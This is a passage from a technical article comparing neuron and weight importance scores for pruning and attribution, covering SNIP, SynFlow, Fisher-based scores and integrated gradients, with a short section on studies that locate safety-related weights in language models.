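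Their SNIP score averages |w·∂f/∂w| over the weights of a kernel, where f is the metric. ActGrad, which they describe as SNIP applied to activations, averages |a·∂f/∂a| over the positions of the kernel's output. Without the absolute values, the sums behind the two averages would be equal, because a kernel's output is linear in its weights. The absolute values make them differ, since opposite effects at different positions can still cancel in SNIP, while opposite effects of different weights can cancel in ActGrad.

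This made little difference when Hamblin and colleagues tested it. They scored kernels on 2,000 images for 60 channels in each network, pruned the network, and correlated the channel's activations before and after pruning. SNIP and ActGrad did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in some cases, and both did better than ranking kernels by the size of their weights. For one channel of AlexNet, keeping 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it was enough to produce activations highly correlated with the originals. But a kernel has only a few weights, while a neuron in a language model can have thousands of outgoing weights, so there is more room for cancellation in the neuron's sum.

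*Pruning via Iterative Ranking of Sensitivity Statistics* (Verdenius, Stol and Forré, 2020) extended SNIP to whole neurons as SNAP-it. It puts the gate before the nonlinearity, so the neuron outputs σ(c_i·z_i). The derivative at c_i = 1 is z_i·∂L/∂z_i, which is also the sum of parameter times gradient over the neuron's incoming weights and bias. This equals gradient times activation for ReLU neurons but not for GELU neurons. The two scores differ for GELU only because they are first-order approximations, since closing a gate before or after the nonlinearity sets the neuron's output to zero.

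SNAP-it prunes in several steps before training and computes new scores at each step. On a subset of ImageNet, VGG-16 reached 85% accuracy with 93% of its neurons removed, compared with 87% for the full network. Removing 90% of the neurons at random gave 82%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on the ranking.

*Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares neuron scores in a mixture-of-experts language model, where each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Its SNIP score sums |w·∂L/∂w| over a neuron's outgoing weights, while its version of gradient times activation averages the absolute value of that product over tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent after pruning on science questions (ARC-c), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

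| Score | ARC-c | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 40.0 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| Gradient | 39.0 | 51.7 | 26.8 |
| Gradient × activation | 38.7 | 46.3 | 26.2 |
| SNIP | 39.2 | 41.5 | 24.4 |
| Weight × activation | 38.2 | 33.7 | 28.7 |
| Weight | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.9 |

Gradient times activation did better than SNIP on mathematics and programming, as one would expect if cancellation between weights matters. But the activation alone, which doesn't estimate any effect on the loss, did better than both. The test is also indirect, because the scores determined how many neurons each expert kept as well as which ones, and Ding and colleagues fine-tuned their models after pruning.

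### The conservation law and layer collapse

Tanaka and colleagues used the equality of incoming and outgoing saliencies to explain why SNIP can destroy a network. If the two sums are equal at every neuron, the total stays the same from one layer to the next. In a fully connected ReLU network without biases, the signed saliencies of each layer's weights all add up to

Σ_c y_c · ∂L/∂y_c,

where the y_c are the network's outputs. For the three-neuron network this is 2.9 × (−0.0522), or −0.151. Any earlier layers of this kind would have the same total, regardless of their size. With biases, the saliencies of the biases in that layer and all later ones have to be added to each layer's total.

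The average saliency in a layer is therefore inversely proportional to the number of weights, so it is a thousand times lower in a layer with a million weights than in a layer with a thousand. The relationship is not exact for SNIP, which takes absolute values, but Tanaka and colleagues found that it nearly holds in VGG-19. Because SNIP ranks the weights of all layers together, most of the weights it removes come from the largest layer. At high pruning rates it can remove that entire layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed. This is called layer collapse, and it leaves the network unable to learn.

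The low scores may be correct, since a single weight in a very large layer may matter little while all the others are present. But SNIP computes every score on the intact network, and the remaining weights become more important as pruning removes the others. Pruning in steps and recomputing the scores helps, because the layer's total score is then spread over fewer weights, raising the average. Tanaka and colleagues found that this delayed layer collapse in SNIP but didn't prevent it.

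Their own method, SynFlow, replaces the loss with a quantity that makes all saliencies positive. It takes the absolute value of every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs:

R = 1ᵀ · |W_L| ⋯ |W_2| · |W_1| · 1.

Here the W are the weight matrices of the L layers. Nothing cancels, so the layers' total scores are exactly equal. Tanaka and colleagues prove that such a score avoids layer collapse whenever possible, provided the weights removed in each step have a combined score below one layer's total. They used 100 steps. In 12 combinations of networks and datasets, SynFlow did better than SNIP when fewer than about one weight in 32 remained, while SNIP was sometimes better when more remained. SynFlow uses no data, so it can't show which neurons a trained network needs for a particular input.

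Tanaka and colleagues discuss experiments by Frankle and colleagues, who shuffled the surviving connections within each layer and found that methods for pruning before training worked just as well. This raises doubts about how much SNIP's ranking contributes, though shuffling seems to matter more in fully connected networks. Where shuffling makes no difference, the scores are useful for deciding how many weights to keep in each layer, but it hardly matters which ones.

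The conservation law also applies to neurons. A neuron's outgoing saliencies add up to its gradient times activation, so the scores have the same total in every layer of a bias-free ReLU network, and their average is lower in wider layers. A single cut-off for the whole network therefore tends to remove neurons from the widest layers first. Related laws describe how weights change during training, and *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) derives them for convolution, attention and skip connections.

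### SNIP on language-model weights

Researchers now use SNIP on trained language models, often to look for weights that make a model refuse harmful requests. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, scores all of a model's weights on a set of harmful prompts. The original SNIP differentiates the average loss over a batch, so a weight's opposite effects on different examples can cancel. Some of these studies avoid this by taking the absolute value of each example's score before averaging.

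In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this for each prompt and apply the score to changes in weights. They fine-tune one copy of a model to unlearn harmful answers and another to give them freely, then subtract the original weights from those of each copy. Multiplying the change in a weight by the weight's gradient estimates the effect of undoing that change. The original weight is thus the baseline, as a contrasting activation is in attribution patching. To limit conflicts when they add both sets of changes to the model, they favor the changes that score high for safety but not for reducing needless refusals.

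The weights SNIP selects depend considerably on the data. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran SNIP on four language models with ten sets of 128 harmful queries and answers, and took the top-scoring weights each time. The weights shared by all ten selections made up between 28% and 46% of those that appeared in at least one, depending on the model and the cut-off. For Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the size of its input and uses no gradient, the share was between 55% and 72%.

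An overlap of 0.28 is still far more than chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost none. But part of the overlap comes from weights that are important for any text. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap for the top 1% fell from 0.29 to 0.18 when Li and colleagues excluded the 2% of weights that scored highest on harmless queries. Two selections also tended to overlap more when their queries were similar in meaning, so a SNIP ranking from one set of prompts may not hold for another.

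## Squared gradients and Fisher information

A Fisher-style score squares a neuron's gradient times activation on each example and then averages the squares. The square removes the sign, and it comes from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, the curvature term that gradient times activation leaves out.

### When the first-order term vanishes

Let L̄ be the loss averaged over the training examples. With one more term than before, the estimated effect of closing the gate m_i is

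L̄(m_i = 0) − L̄(m_i = 1) ≈ −∂L̄/∂m_i + ½ ∂²L̄/∂m_i².

As before, the derivative with respect to the gate is the sum of weight times gradient over the neuron's outgoing weights w_ki. When training has run until L̄ stops falling, the weights are at a stationary point, where every ∂L̄/∂w_ki is zero. The first-order term is then zero too, and half the curvature remains.

This argument applies only to the average training loss. The derivative is usually not zero on a single example, and its average need not be zero on new data or for another metric, such as a logit. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also leaves a nonzero derivative. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, training stops where ∂L̄/∂w_ki = −λ·w_ki. The first-order estimate for removing the neuron is then λ·Σ_k w_ki² instead of zero.

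Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 pruning method, started from the same expansion but applied it to single weights. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) restates the predicted rise in loss from removing a weight θ as ½θ²H, where H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. A gate has the value 1, so its predicted rise is half the second derivative with respect to the gate. Optimal Brain Damage needs an additional backward pass to compute second derivatives. Fisher-style scores replace them with the squares of first derivatives, which an ordinary backward pass already provides.

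### From curvature to squared gradients

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, derived this replacement while pruning networks that predict where people look in an image. Let q(y) be the probability that the network gives to label y, so that the loss is −log q(y). Differentiating twice with respect to a gate m gives

−∂² log q(y)/∂m² = (∂ log q(y)/∂m)² − (1/q(y)) · ∂²q(y)/∂m².

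Suppose that each label occurs as often as the network predicts. Averaging over labels then weights each term by q(y). In the last term, q(y) cancels 1/q(y) and leaves Σ_y ∂²q(y)/∂m². This is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 for every value of the gate. The average curvature therefore equals the average squared first derivative, which is the Fisher information of the gate.

Theis and colleagues then estimate the average from N examples with their actual labels. The predicted rise in loss from removing neuron i becomes

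(1/2N) · Σ_n g_ni²,

where g_ni is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the gate, or gradient times activation. For an image channel, they add up the products over all positions before squaring. Each step from the exact effect to this formula has its own assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Drop the third and higher derivatives | The loss is nearly quadratic between gate values 1 and 0 |
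| Drop the first derivative | The weights are at a stationary point of the average training loss |
| Replace the curvature with the Fisher information | The network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels |
| Use the labels in the data | The same match, and enough examples to average over |

Theis and colleagues found that keeping the first-order term made pruning worse. This may be because the term's true average is close to zero after training, so an estimate from a limited sample is mostly noise.

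Wang and colleagues derive the Fisher information differently. They split the curvature of the loss into two parts, the first due to the loss function and the second due to the curvature of the network's outputs, such as its logits. They treat the second part as negligible near a minimum, and for the usual classification loss the first part equals the Fisher information. In the three-neuron network the logit is linear in each gate, so the second part is exactly zero and the curvature equals the Fisher information even if the network's probabilities are wrong.

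### The same score from KL divergence

Theis and colleagues also give a derivation that doesn't require the network to fit the data. It replaces the loss with the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the intact network and those of the network with a gate closed. The first derivative of this divergence is zero at the intact network, trained or not, which is why attribution patching fails with it. The leading term is therefore the second-order one, which is half the Fisher information.

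KL divergence weights each label by the probability the intact network gives it, so the labels come from the network by definition. But the last line of the derivation replaces them with the labels in the data, which again assumes that the two match.

For the three-neuron network, the estimate and the measured quantities are as follows.

| Neuron | Half the Fisher information | KL divergence after removal | Exact effect on the loss |
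|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2225 | 0.5344 | +0.6908 |
| 2 | 0.0556 | 0.0886 | +0.1669 |
| 3 | 0.0633 | 0.0409 | −0.0425 |

The score ranks the neurons 1, 3, 2, as gradient times activation does. The true order is 1, 2, 3 by both KL divergence and the size of the change in loss. The score also can't be negative, so it doesn't show that the network would do better on this input without neuron 3.

### True and empirical Fisher information

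The true Fisher information averages over labels drawn from the network's own predictions, while the empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data. The two can differ greatly.

In the three-neuron network, the correct answer "yes" has probability 0.948. With this label, the derivative of the loss with respect to a gate is −0.0522w, where w is the neuron's output weight. With the label "no" it would be 0.948w. The true Fisher information weights both squares by the probabilities of their labels:

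0.948 · (0.0522w)² + 0.0522 · (0.948w)² = 0.0494w².

The empirical Fisher uses only the label "yes" and gives (0.0522w)² = 0.0027w², which is 18 times smaller than the true Fisher. About 95% of the true value comes from the answer "no", which is not in the data and to which the network assigns a low probability. The true Fisher is p/(1 − p) times the empirical one, where p is the probability of the correct answer, so the ratio grows as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer.

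On one example, this ratio is the same for every neuron and doesn't affect the ranking, but over several examples it can change the ranking. Suppose neuron X adds 2 to the logit on an example where p is 0.948, neuron Y adds 0.8 on another where p is 0.5, and neither affects the other's example. The true Fisher information, summed over the two examples, is 0.198 for X and 0.160 for Y. The empirical values are 0.011 and 0.160, so Y now ranks far above X. The empirical Fisher gives little weight to neurons that the network uses on examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence.

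The two versions agree on average if the network's probabilities are accurate. Among many examples with a predicted probability of 0.948, about 5% would then have the other label, and their large squared gradients would make up the difference. A network that has learned its training examples almost perfectly gets fewer of them wrong than its probabilities imply.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig criticized substituting the empirical Fisher information for the true one in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019). Berman, Fu and colleagues summarize the problem in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026): the two versions match at a perfectly fitted optimum but not in general, and the empirical one can be a poor substitute for curvature elsewhere. The critique concerns natural gradient descent, a training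 method that uses the Fisher information to scale its steps. Errors in the scaling affect every step, while a ranking needs only the right order. Li, Dangel and colleagues note in *Fishers for Free?* (2025) that the empirical version remains popular for measuring importance because it takes less computation.

For neurons, the true version needs only a small change. One can sample a label from the network's predictions and use it in the backward pass or, if there are few labels, run one pass for each and weight the squared gradients by the labels' predicted probabilities. Both versions need a separate derivative for every example. This is awkward for weights because standard software sums their gradients over a batch, and Li and colleagues report that researchers therefore often process one example at a time. Gates avoid this problem because a backward pass keeps activations and their gradients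 separate for each example.

### How averaging changes the ranking

Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so on a single example a Fisher-style score ranks neurons exactly as the absolute value of gradient times activation does. The rankings can differ only when the scores are averaged over several examples. Suppose three neurons have the following gate gradients on four examples.

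| Neuron | Gate gradients | Absolute value of the mean | Mean absolute value | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| C | 2.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.44 |
| Ranking | | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B |

The absolute value of the mean is the size of the first-order estimate of the change in average loss. It puts A last because A's helpful and harmful effects cancel. The mean absolute value counts every effect in proportion to its size. The mean square gives extra weight to large effects, so C comes first although it matters on only one example. This extra weight can greatly change the ranking of neurons that are rarely active. A neuron with a gate gradient of 30 on one token in a thousand, and zero on the rest, has a mean absolute value of 0.03 and a mean square of 0.9. A neuron with a gradient of 0.5 on every token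 has a mean absolute value of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.25, so the two measures rank these neurons in opposite orders.

The mean square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. At a stationary point, the mean over the training data is zero, so the Fisher-style score is the variance of the gate gradient, and a neuron like B could not occur. If the gradients are also normally distributed, the mean absolute value and the mean square both depend only on the standard deviation and give the same ranking. At a stationary point, the two scores can therefore rank neurons differently only if the neurons' gradient distributions have different shapes, as those of A and C do.

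Using squared rather than absolute gradients has made little difference in pruning tests. Theis and colleagues removed channels from a gaze-prediction network without retraining and found that their score did as well as the mean absolute value used by Molchanov and colleagues in 2016. Ranking by average activation or weight size did poorly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression*, removed half the computation from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and then retrained it. Accuracy was 76.4% with squared gradients and 75.8% with absolute gradients. Dividing the scores by the memory each removal saved made more difference. Without this step, accuracy was 74.9%.

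Squaring gives a neuron's larger effects more weight, and the extreme form of this is to rank each neuron by its single largest effect. Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, tried a version of this extreme. They computed the absolute first-order score separately for each class of image, then fine-tuned only the neurons with the highest scores. They separated the classes because a neuron that detects whiskers, for example, might matter mainly for cats. Taking the maximum over classes overrated neurons that mattered for just one class and lowered overall accuracy. Averaging the minimum, the maximum and the nine deciles between them did slightly better than the plain average over classes.

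### Squared scores and measured effects

In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) define a neuron's importance as the squared change in loss when it is removed, so a neuron can count as important whether its removal raises or lowers the loss. Some removals lower the loss because training uses small random batches and may stop at a point that isn't a minimum, whereas Optimal Brain Damage assumes that every removal raises it. The first-order estimate of the squared change is the squared gate gradient. They also test a second-order estimate, which includes the curvature before squaring.

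They link their score to the Fisher information, but their main method differs by averaging the gate gradient over each batch before squaring it, then averaging the squares over batches. For batches of n randomly drawn examples, the expected score is the square of the mean gate gradient plus the gradient's variance divided by n. The batch size therefore affects the ranking of A, B and C.

| Examples per batch | A | B | C | Ranking |
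|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.44 | C, A, B |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.90 | C, B, A |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.63 | B, C, A |

As batches get larger, the ranking approaches a ranking by the absolute value of the mean. If every neuron's mean is exactly zero, changing the batch size scales all scores by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

To test the scores, Molchanov and colleagues set each filter of three ImageNet classifiers to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in loss on a few thousand images. The table gives Spearman correlations between the scores and these measured changes, pooling filters from all layers.

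| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate gradient, averaged over the batch, then squared | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Gate gradient, squared for each example | 0.944 | 0.982 | 0.944 |
| Weight × gradient, squared for each weight, then added up | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
| Gradient × activation, 2016 version | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| Size of the weights | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

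These are among the highest correlations between any gradient-based score and the effect of actually removing neurons. The correlations are lower within individual layers, where the main method averaged 0.870 for ResNet-101 and 0.849 for DenseNet-201, so part of the agreement comes from distinguishing important layers from unimportant ones. Squaring each example's contribution separately, as the Fisher information requires, was slightly better on DenseNet-201 and slightly worse on the other two networks. The effect of removal is measured as the change in average loss, where opposite effects on different images cancel, so averaging before squaring arguably matches it more closely.

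Like adding up SNIP scores, squaring each weight's contribution separately ignores cancellation within the neuron. But adding the contributions before squaring isn't always better in practice. Molchanov and colleagues found that for large sets of weights the sum correlated poorly with measured importance, because the average gradients tend to zero as training converges.

The position of the gate mattered more than whether gradients were squared before or after averaging. Batch normalization cancels the first-order effect of a gate placed just before it, as it does for a neuron's incoming weights. In ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, moving the gates from after the normalization to before it lowered the correlation from 0.924 to 0.295. When each example's gradient was squared before averaging, the correlation fell only from 0.924 to 0.900. This is probably because the normalization makes the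 gate gradients sum to zero over a batch, while each example's gradient can still be large.

On the same network, the second-order estimate reached a correlation of 0.957 and Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.901. Yet pruning by Optimal Brain Damage worked badly without retraining. Molchanov and colleagues had squared its estimates to compute the correlation, but pruned by the signed values, as the original method prescribes. They therefore removed the neurons with the most negative estimates first, which made the network unstable.

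The scores also become outdated as pruning proceeds. Removing 10,000 neurons from ResNet-101 in one step and then retraining left an error of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when the researchers removed 100 at a time and recomputed the scores. Milder gradual pruning cut the network's computation by 40% and raised its error by only 0.02 percentage points.

### Removing several neurons together

The second-order estimate for removing one neuron needs only that neuron's own curvature. Removing two adds a term for their interaction, which most methods ignore. In a small example from Wang and colleagues with two strongly interacting weights, the estimated increase in loss is 0.5 for each weight alone, but removing both raises the loss by 1.99, almost twice the sum of the two estimates.

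The Fisher information estimates the interaction between neurons i and j as the average of g_ni·g_nj, the product of their gate gradients. If two neurons both have the gradients of neuron A (1, −1, 1, −1), each has a mean square of 1, but the sum of their gradients has a mean square of 4. If one neuron's gradients have the opposite signs, the two cancel and the mean square of the sum is zero.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues use these interactions to prune BERT in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (2022). They put a gate on each attention head and MLP neuron, about 37,000 in all, and compute the empirical Fisher from 2,000 examples. They first choose which gates to close by minimizing the sum of their separate scores, subject to a limit on computation. Then they swap closed gates for open ones in the same layer whenever this lowers the estimate that includes interactions.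 Finally, they rescale the remaining gates to keep each layer's output close to the original.

Because this method involves no retraining, its results reflect the choice of neurons more directly than most pruning results do. With 40% of the computation removed, accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 81.2% using the separate scores. The exchanges raised it to 81.8%, and the rescaling to 82.5%. Over eight tasks, the exchanges added 0.6 points on average and the rescaling another 1.3. Kwon and colleagues also report much larger losses when pruning by weight size or by an earlier gradient-based score, but they pruned every layer equally in those tests, so the comparison doesn't separate the ranking of neurons from the choice of how many to remove from each layer.

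Sometimes a network's design requires several channels to be removed together. A residual connection adds a layer's output to that of an earlier layer, so removing a channel from one layer saves little unless the matching channel is removed too. Liu and colleagues give such channels one shared gate. By the chain rule, the gate's derivative is the sum of the channels' separate derivatives, and they square this sum on each example. Two channels with gradients of 0.5 and 0.4 then score 0.81 together, while gradients of 0.5 and −0.4 score 0.01. Adding the separate squares would give 0.41 in both cases. With half of ResNet-50's computation removed, the network ran 1.79 times as fast as the original when they pruned coupled channels and 1.30 times as fast when they pruned only uncoupled channels. Accuracy was about the same.

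### Estimates recycled from training

Adam, the most common training algorithm for large networks, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. Li and colleagues tested whether this average can replace the Fisher information. It differs from the Fisher information because Adam squares the gradient after averaging it over a batch, and because the running average includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different.

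The order of averaging would not matter if the labels were drawn from the network. Each example's gradient would then average to zero over the possible labels, and the labels of different examples would be independent. The cross terms in the squared sum would vanish on average, so the expected square of the sum would equal the sum of the expected squares. In the three-neuron network, the two gate gradients average to 0.948·(−0.0522w) + 0.0522·(0.948w) = 0. This cancellation fails when the labels come from the data, as they do in Adam.

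Li and colleagues pruned 25%, 50% and 75% of the weights of an image classifier. The squared gradients recycled from Adam did slightly worse than the empirical Fisher and much better than random removal. Recycling saved little time here, since computing the Fisher took only 2.5 seconds, but in another application it took more than 14 hours. The recycled values are also limited for ranking neurons, because Adam stores a separate square for each weight. Squaring removes the signs, so one can't reconstruct the square of a neuron's summed contributions.

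### Fisher distance and large removals

Berman and colleagues object that the expansion is valid only for very small changes, while removing a weight means moving it all the way to zero. They propose to measure the length of that path instead. At each point on the way from its current value to zero, the square root of the weight's Fisher information gives the rate at which the network's output probabilities change. Adding up these rates along the path gives the Fisher distance,

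d = ∫ √F(θ) dθ, taken from 0 to |θ|

for a positive weight, and likewise for a negative one. If F stays constant along the path, the distance is |θ|·√F. Its square is θ²F, twice the estimate of Theis and colleagues, so the rankings are the same as long as both use the same version of the Fisher information.

The same calculation works for gates. If F is held constant, the distances for the three example neurons are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.36, so neuron 3 again ranks above neuron 2. Updating F along the path gives 1.16, 0.46 and 0.25, which ranks them correctly. Closing neuron 2's gate makes the network less certain, so F rises, while closing neuron 3's gate makes it more certain, so F falls.

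However, following the path hardly helped in the experiments of Berman and colleagues. They used the true Fisher information to prune the weights of two small networks without retraining. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained, averaged over pruning levels from 0% to 100% of the weights.

| Network and dataset | Weight size | Constant F, computed once | Constant F, recomputed at each step | F along the path |
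|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.924 | 0.928 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Transformer, handwritten digits | 0.764 | 0.783 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.751 | 0.791 | 0.791 |

Recomputing the scores after each round of pruning considerably improved the results for the transformer. Also following the path took up to 10,720 times as long and made almost no further difference. Berman and colleagues also tested a weight's Fisher information without including the weight's size, and this did worse than weight size alone in three of the four cases. That result isn't evidence against the score of Theis and colleagues, which includes the squared weight.

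These experiments also do not show whether the expansion is accurate enough for neurons. Removing one weight out of hundreds of thousands usually changes a network very little, so its Fisher information changes little along the path. But removing a neuron switches off all its outgoing weights at once, and in the three-neuron network this change was large enough that the expansion ranked two neurons in the wrong order.

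## Integrated gradients for hidden neurons

Gradient times activation assumes that the gradient stays constant as a neuron's activation goes to its baseline. Integrated gradients avoid this assumption by averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual value, then multiplying the average by the difference between the two. The method was originally designed to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Researchers have extended it to hidden neurons in several ways, which differ in what they vary along the path and can rank the same neurons differently.

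### The method for inputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to divide a network's output among its inputs. Let x be the actual input and x′ a baseline, such as a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, like a photograph that gradually brightens from black. The score of input j is

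IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂x_j dα,

where L is the metric and the derivative is the one at the moving point. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m points, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.

This solves the problem of saturation, where the output depends on an input but no longer responds to small changes in it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1), the function used earlier to show that gradient times activation can miss an effect. With an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

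Integrated gradients also have the property of completeness, which means that the scores add up to the total change in the metric:

Σ_j IG_j = L(x) − L(x′).

The proof is short. As α increases, input j changes at the constant rate x_j − x′_j, so by the chain rule

dL/dα = Σ_j (x_j − x′_j) · ∂L/∂x_j.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. A score of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 units of the change in output.

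Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished errors in the scores from errors in the network. For example, blanking out high-scoring pixels produces unnatural images, and the output may drop only because the network never saw anything like them in training. Besides completeness, they require that two networks computing the same function get the same scores, that an input that doesn't affect the output gets zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks equal the same weighted sum of their scores. A theorem from economics shows that only methods that integrate the gradient along a path satisfy all of these. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such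 uniqueness results depend on assumptions, since each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

The axioms also don't require an input's score to match the effect of removing it. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each a score of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, but no complete method can give both inputs a score of 1, because its scores must add up to the total change in output, which is also 1.

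### Moving one neuron alone

For a hidden neuron with activation a_i and baseline b_i, the simplest version moves only that neuron. Everything before it keeps its actual value, and the network recomputes everything after it. Write L(u) for the metric when the neuron's activation is u. The score is

(a_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ L′(b_i + α(a_i − b_i)) dα.

Substituting u = b_i + α(a_i − b_i) turns this into the integral of L′(u) from b_i to a_i. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals L(a_i) − L(b_i), the metric with the neuron on minus the metric with it off. The negative of this difference is the exact effect of deactivating the neuron. This also holds for ReLU networks, whose derivative jumps at some points, because the metric is still continuous.

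For neuron 1 of the running example, the logit along the path is −0.1 + 3α. The loss falls from 0.7444 at α = 0 to 0.0536 at α = 1, so the score is −0.6908. The removal effect is the negative of the score, +0.6908, which matches the earlier measurement.

This version is exact but useless as a shortcut, because a single forward pass with the neuron switched off gives the same answer. Each gradient on the path, except the one at the neuron's actual activation, needs a forward and a backward pass for that neuron alone. Practical versions therefore change the activations of many neurons at once, so that each backward pass provides a gradient for all of them.

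### Moving a whole layer

A layer can take the place of the input. All its neurons then move together from their baselines to their actual activations, and the score of neuron i is again a_i − b_i times its average gradient. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method to internal neurons and lists another property, affine scale invariance, which means that shifting or stretching the inputs and baseline leaves the scores unchanged if the model is adjusted to match. The scores of neurons therefore don't depend on the arbitrary units of their activations, which is also true of gradient times activation.

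However, the gradient for one neuron now depends on the activations of the others. In the three-neuron network with a zero baseline, all activations equal α, so the logit is 2.9α. The loss falls at an average rate of 0.2205 per unit of logit along this path, compared with 0.0522 at the end of the path. Multiplying 0.2205 by each neuron's output weight gives the estimated effect of removing that neuron.

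| Neuron | Gradient times activation | Whole layer moving | Neuron moving alone (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1565 | +0.6616 | +0.6908 |
| 2 | +0.0782 | +0.3308 | +0.1669 |
| 3 | −0.0834 | −0.3529 | −0.0425 |

The layer scores add up to 0.640, the rise in loss when all three neurons are off, and the estimate for neuron 1 is now close to its exact effect. But neuron 3 still ranks above neuron 2, because all three neurons share the same average rate and the scores again rank them by their contributions to the logit. When each neuron moves alone, the average rate is 0.230 for neuron 1, 0.111 for neuron 2 and 0.027 for neuron 3. For neurons 2 and 3, the layer scores are even further from the exact effects than gradient times activation is. The path passes through states where all three neurons are nearly off and the network is unsure of the answer, while removing neuron 2 or 3 alone never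 makes it that unsure.

### Moving the input: conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues instead move the network's input from x′ to x and let the hidden neurons follow. They split the integrated gradients of the inputs by the chain rule and keep the part that passes through a given neuron. If y is the neuron's activation, its conductance is

Cond(y) = Σ_j (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ (∂L/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_j) dα.

The conductances of a layer add up to L(x) − L(x′) if every route from input to output passes through that layer. The MLP neurons of a single transformer block don't meet this condition because skip connections carry information around the block.

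Computed this way, conductance requires the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly, and limited their image test to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that these derivatives are unnecessary. The factor x_j − x′_j is the rate at which input j changes with α, so adding (x_j − x′_j)·∂y/∂x_j over all inputs gives dy/dα, the rate at which the neuron changes. Therefore

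Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂L/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα ≈ Σ_k (∂L/∂y)_k · (y_k − y_{k−1}),

where y_k is the neuron's activation at step k. Each step needs only the activations and an ordinary backward pass. The formula also shows that conductance is a layer version of integrated gradients. The layer still goes from its baseline activations to its actual ones, but along the curve that the earlier layers trace out instead of a straight line.

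Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with internal influence, an earlier score that averages the gradient along the same path but doesn't multiply it by the change in activation. On the image classifier, which has 5,484 filters, removing an average of 3.7 filters with high conductance changed the predicted label. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten removals. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label on only 5 images. On the sentiment classifier, the measured effects of removal correlated at −0.43 with internal influence and at 0.88 with conductance. The change in activation is therefore as necessary in a path method as it is in gradient times activation.

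Dhamdhere and colleagues report no removal counts for gradient times activation, so the counts don't show that integrating along the path helps. Gradient times activation had the higher correlations with measured effects, which may be partly due to a difference in baselines. The researchers removed a filter by setting its bias to −∞, which makes its output zero, and gradient times activation estimates the effect of exactly this change. Conductance measures the change from the filter's activation on the baseline input, which can differ from zero.

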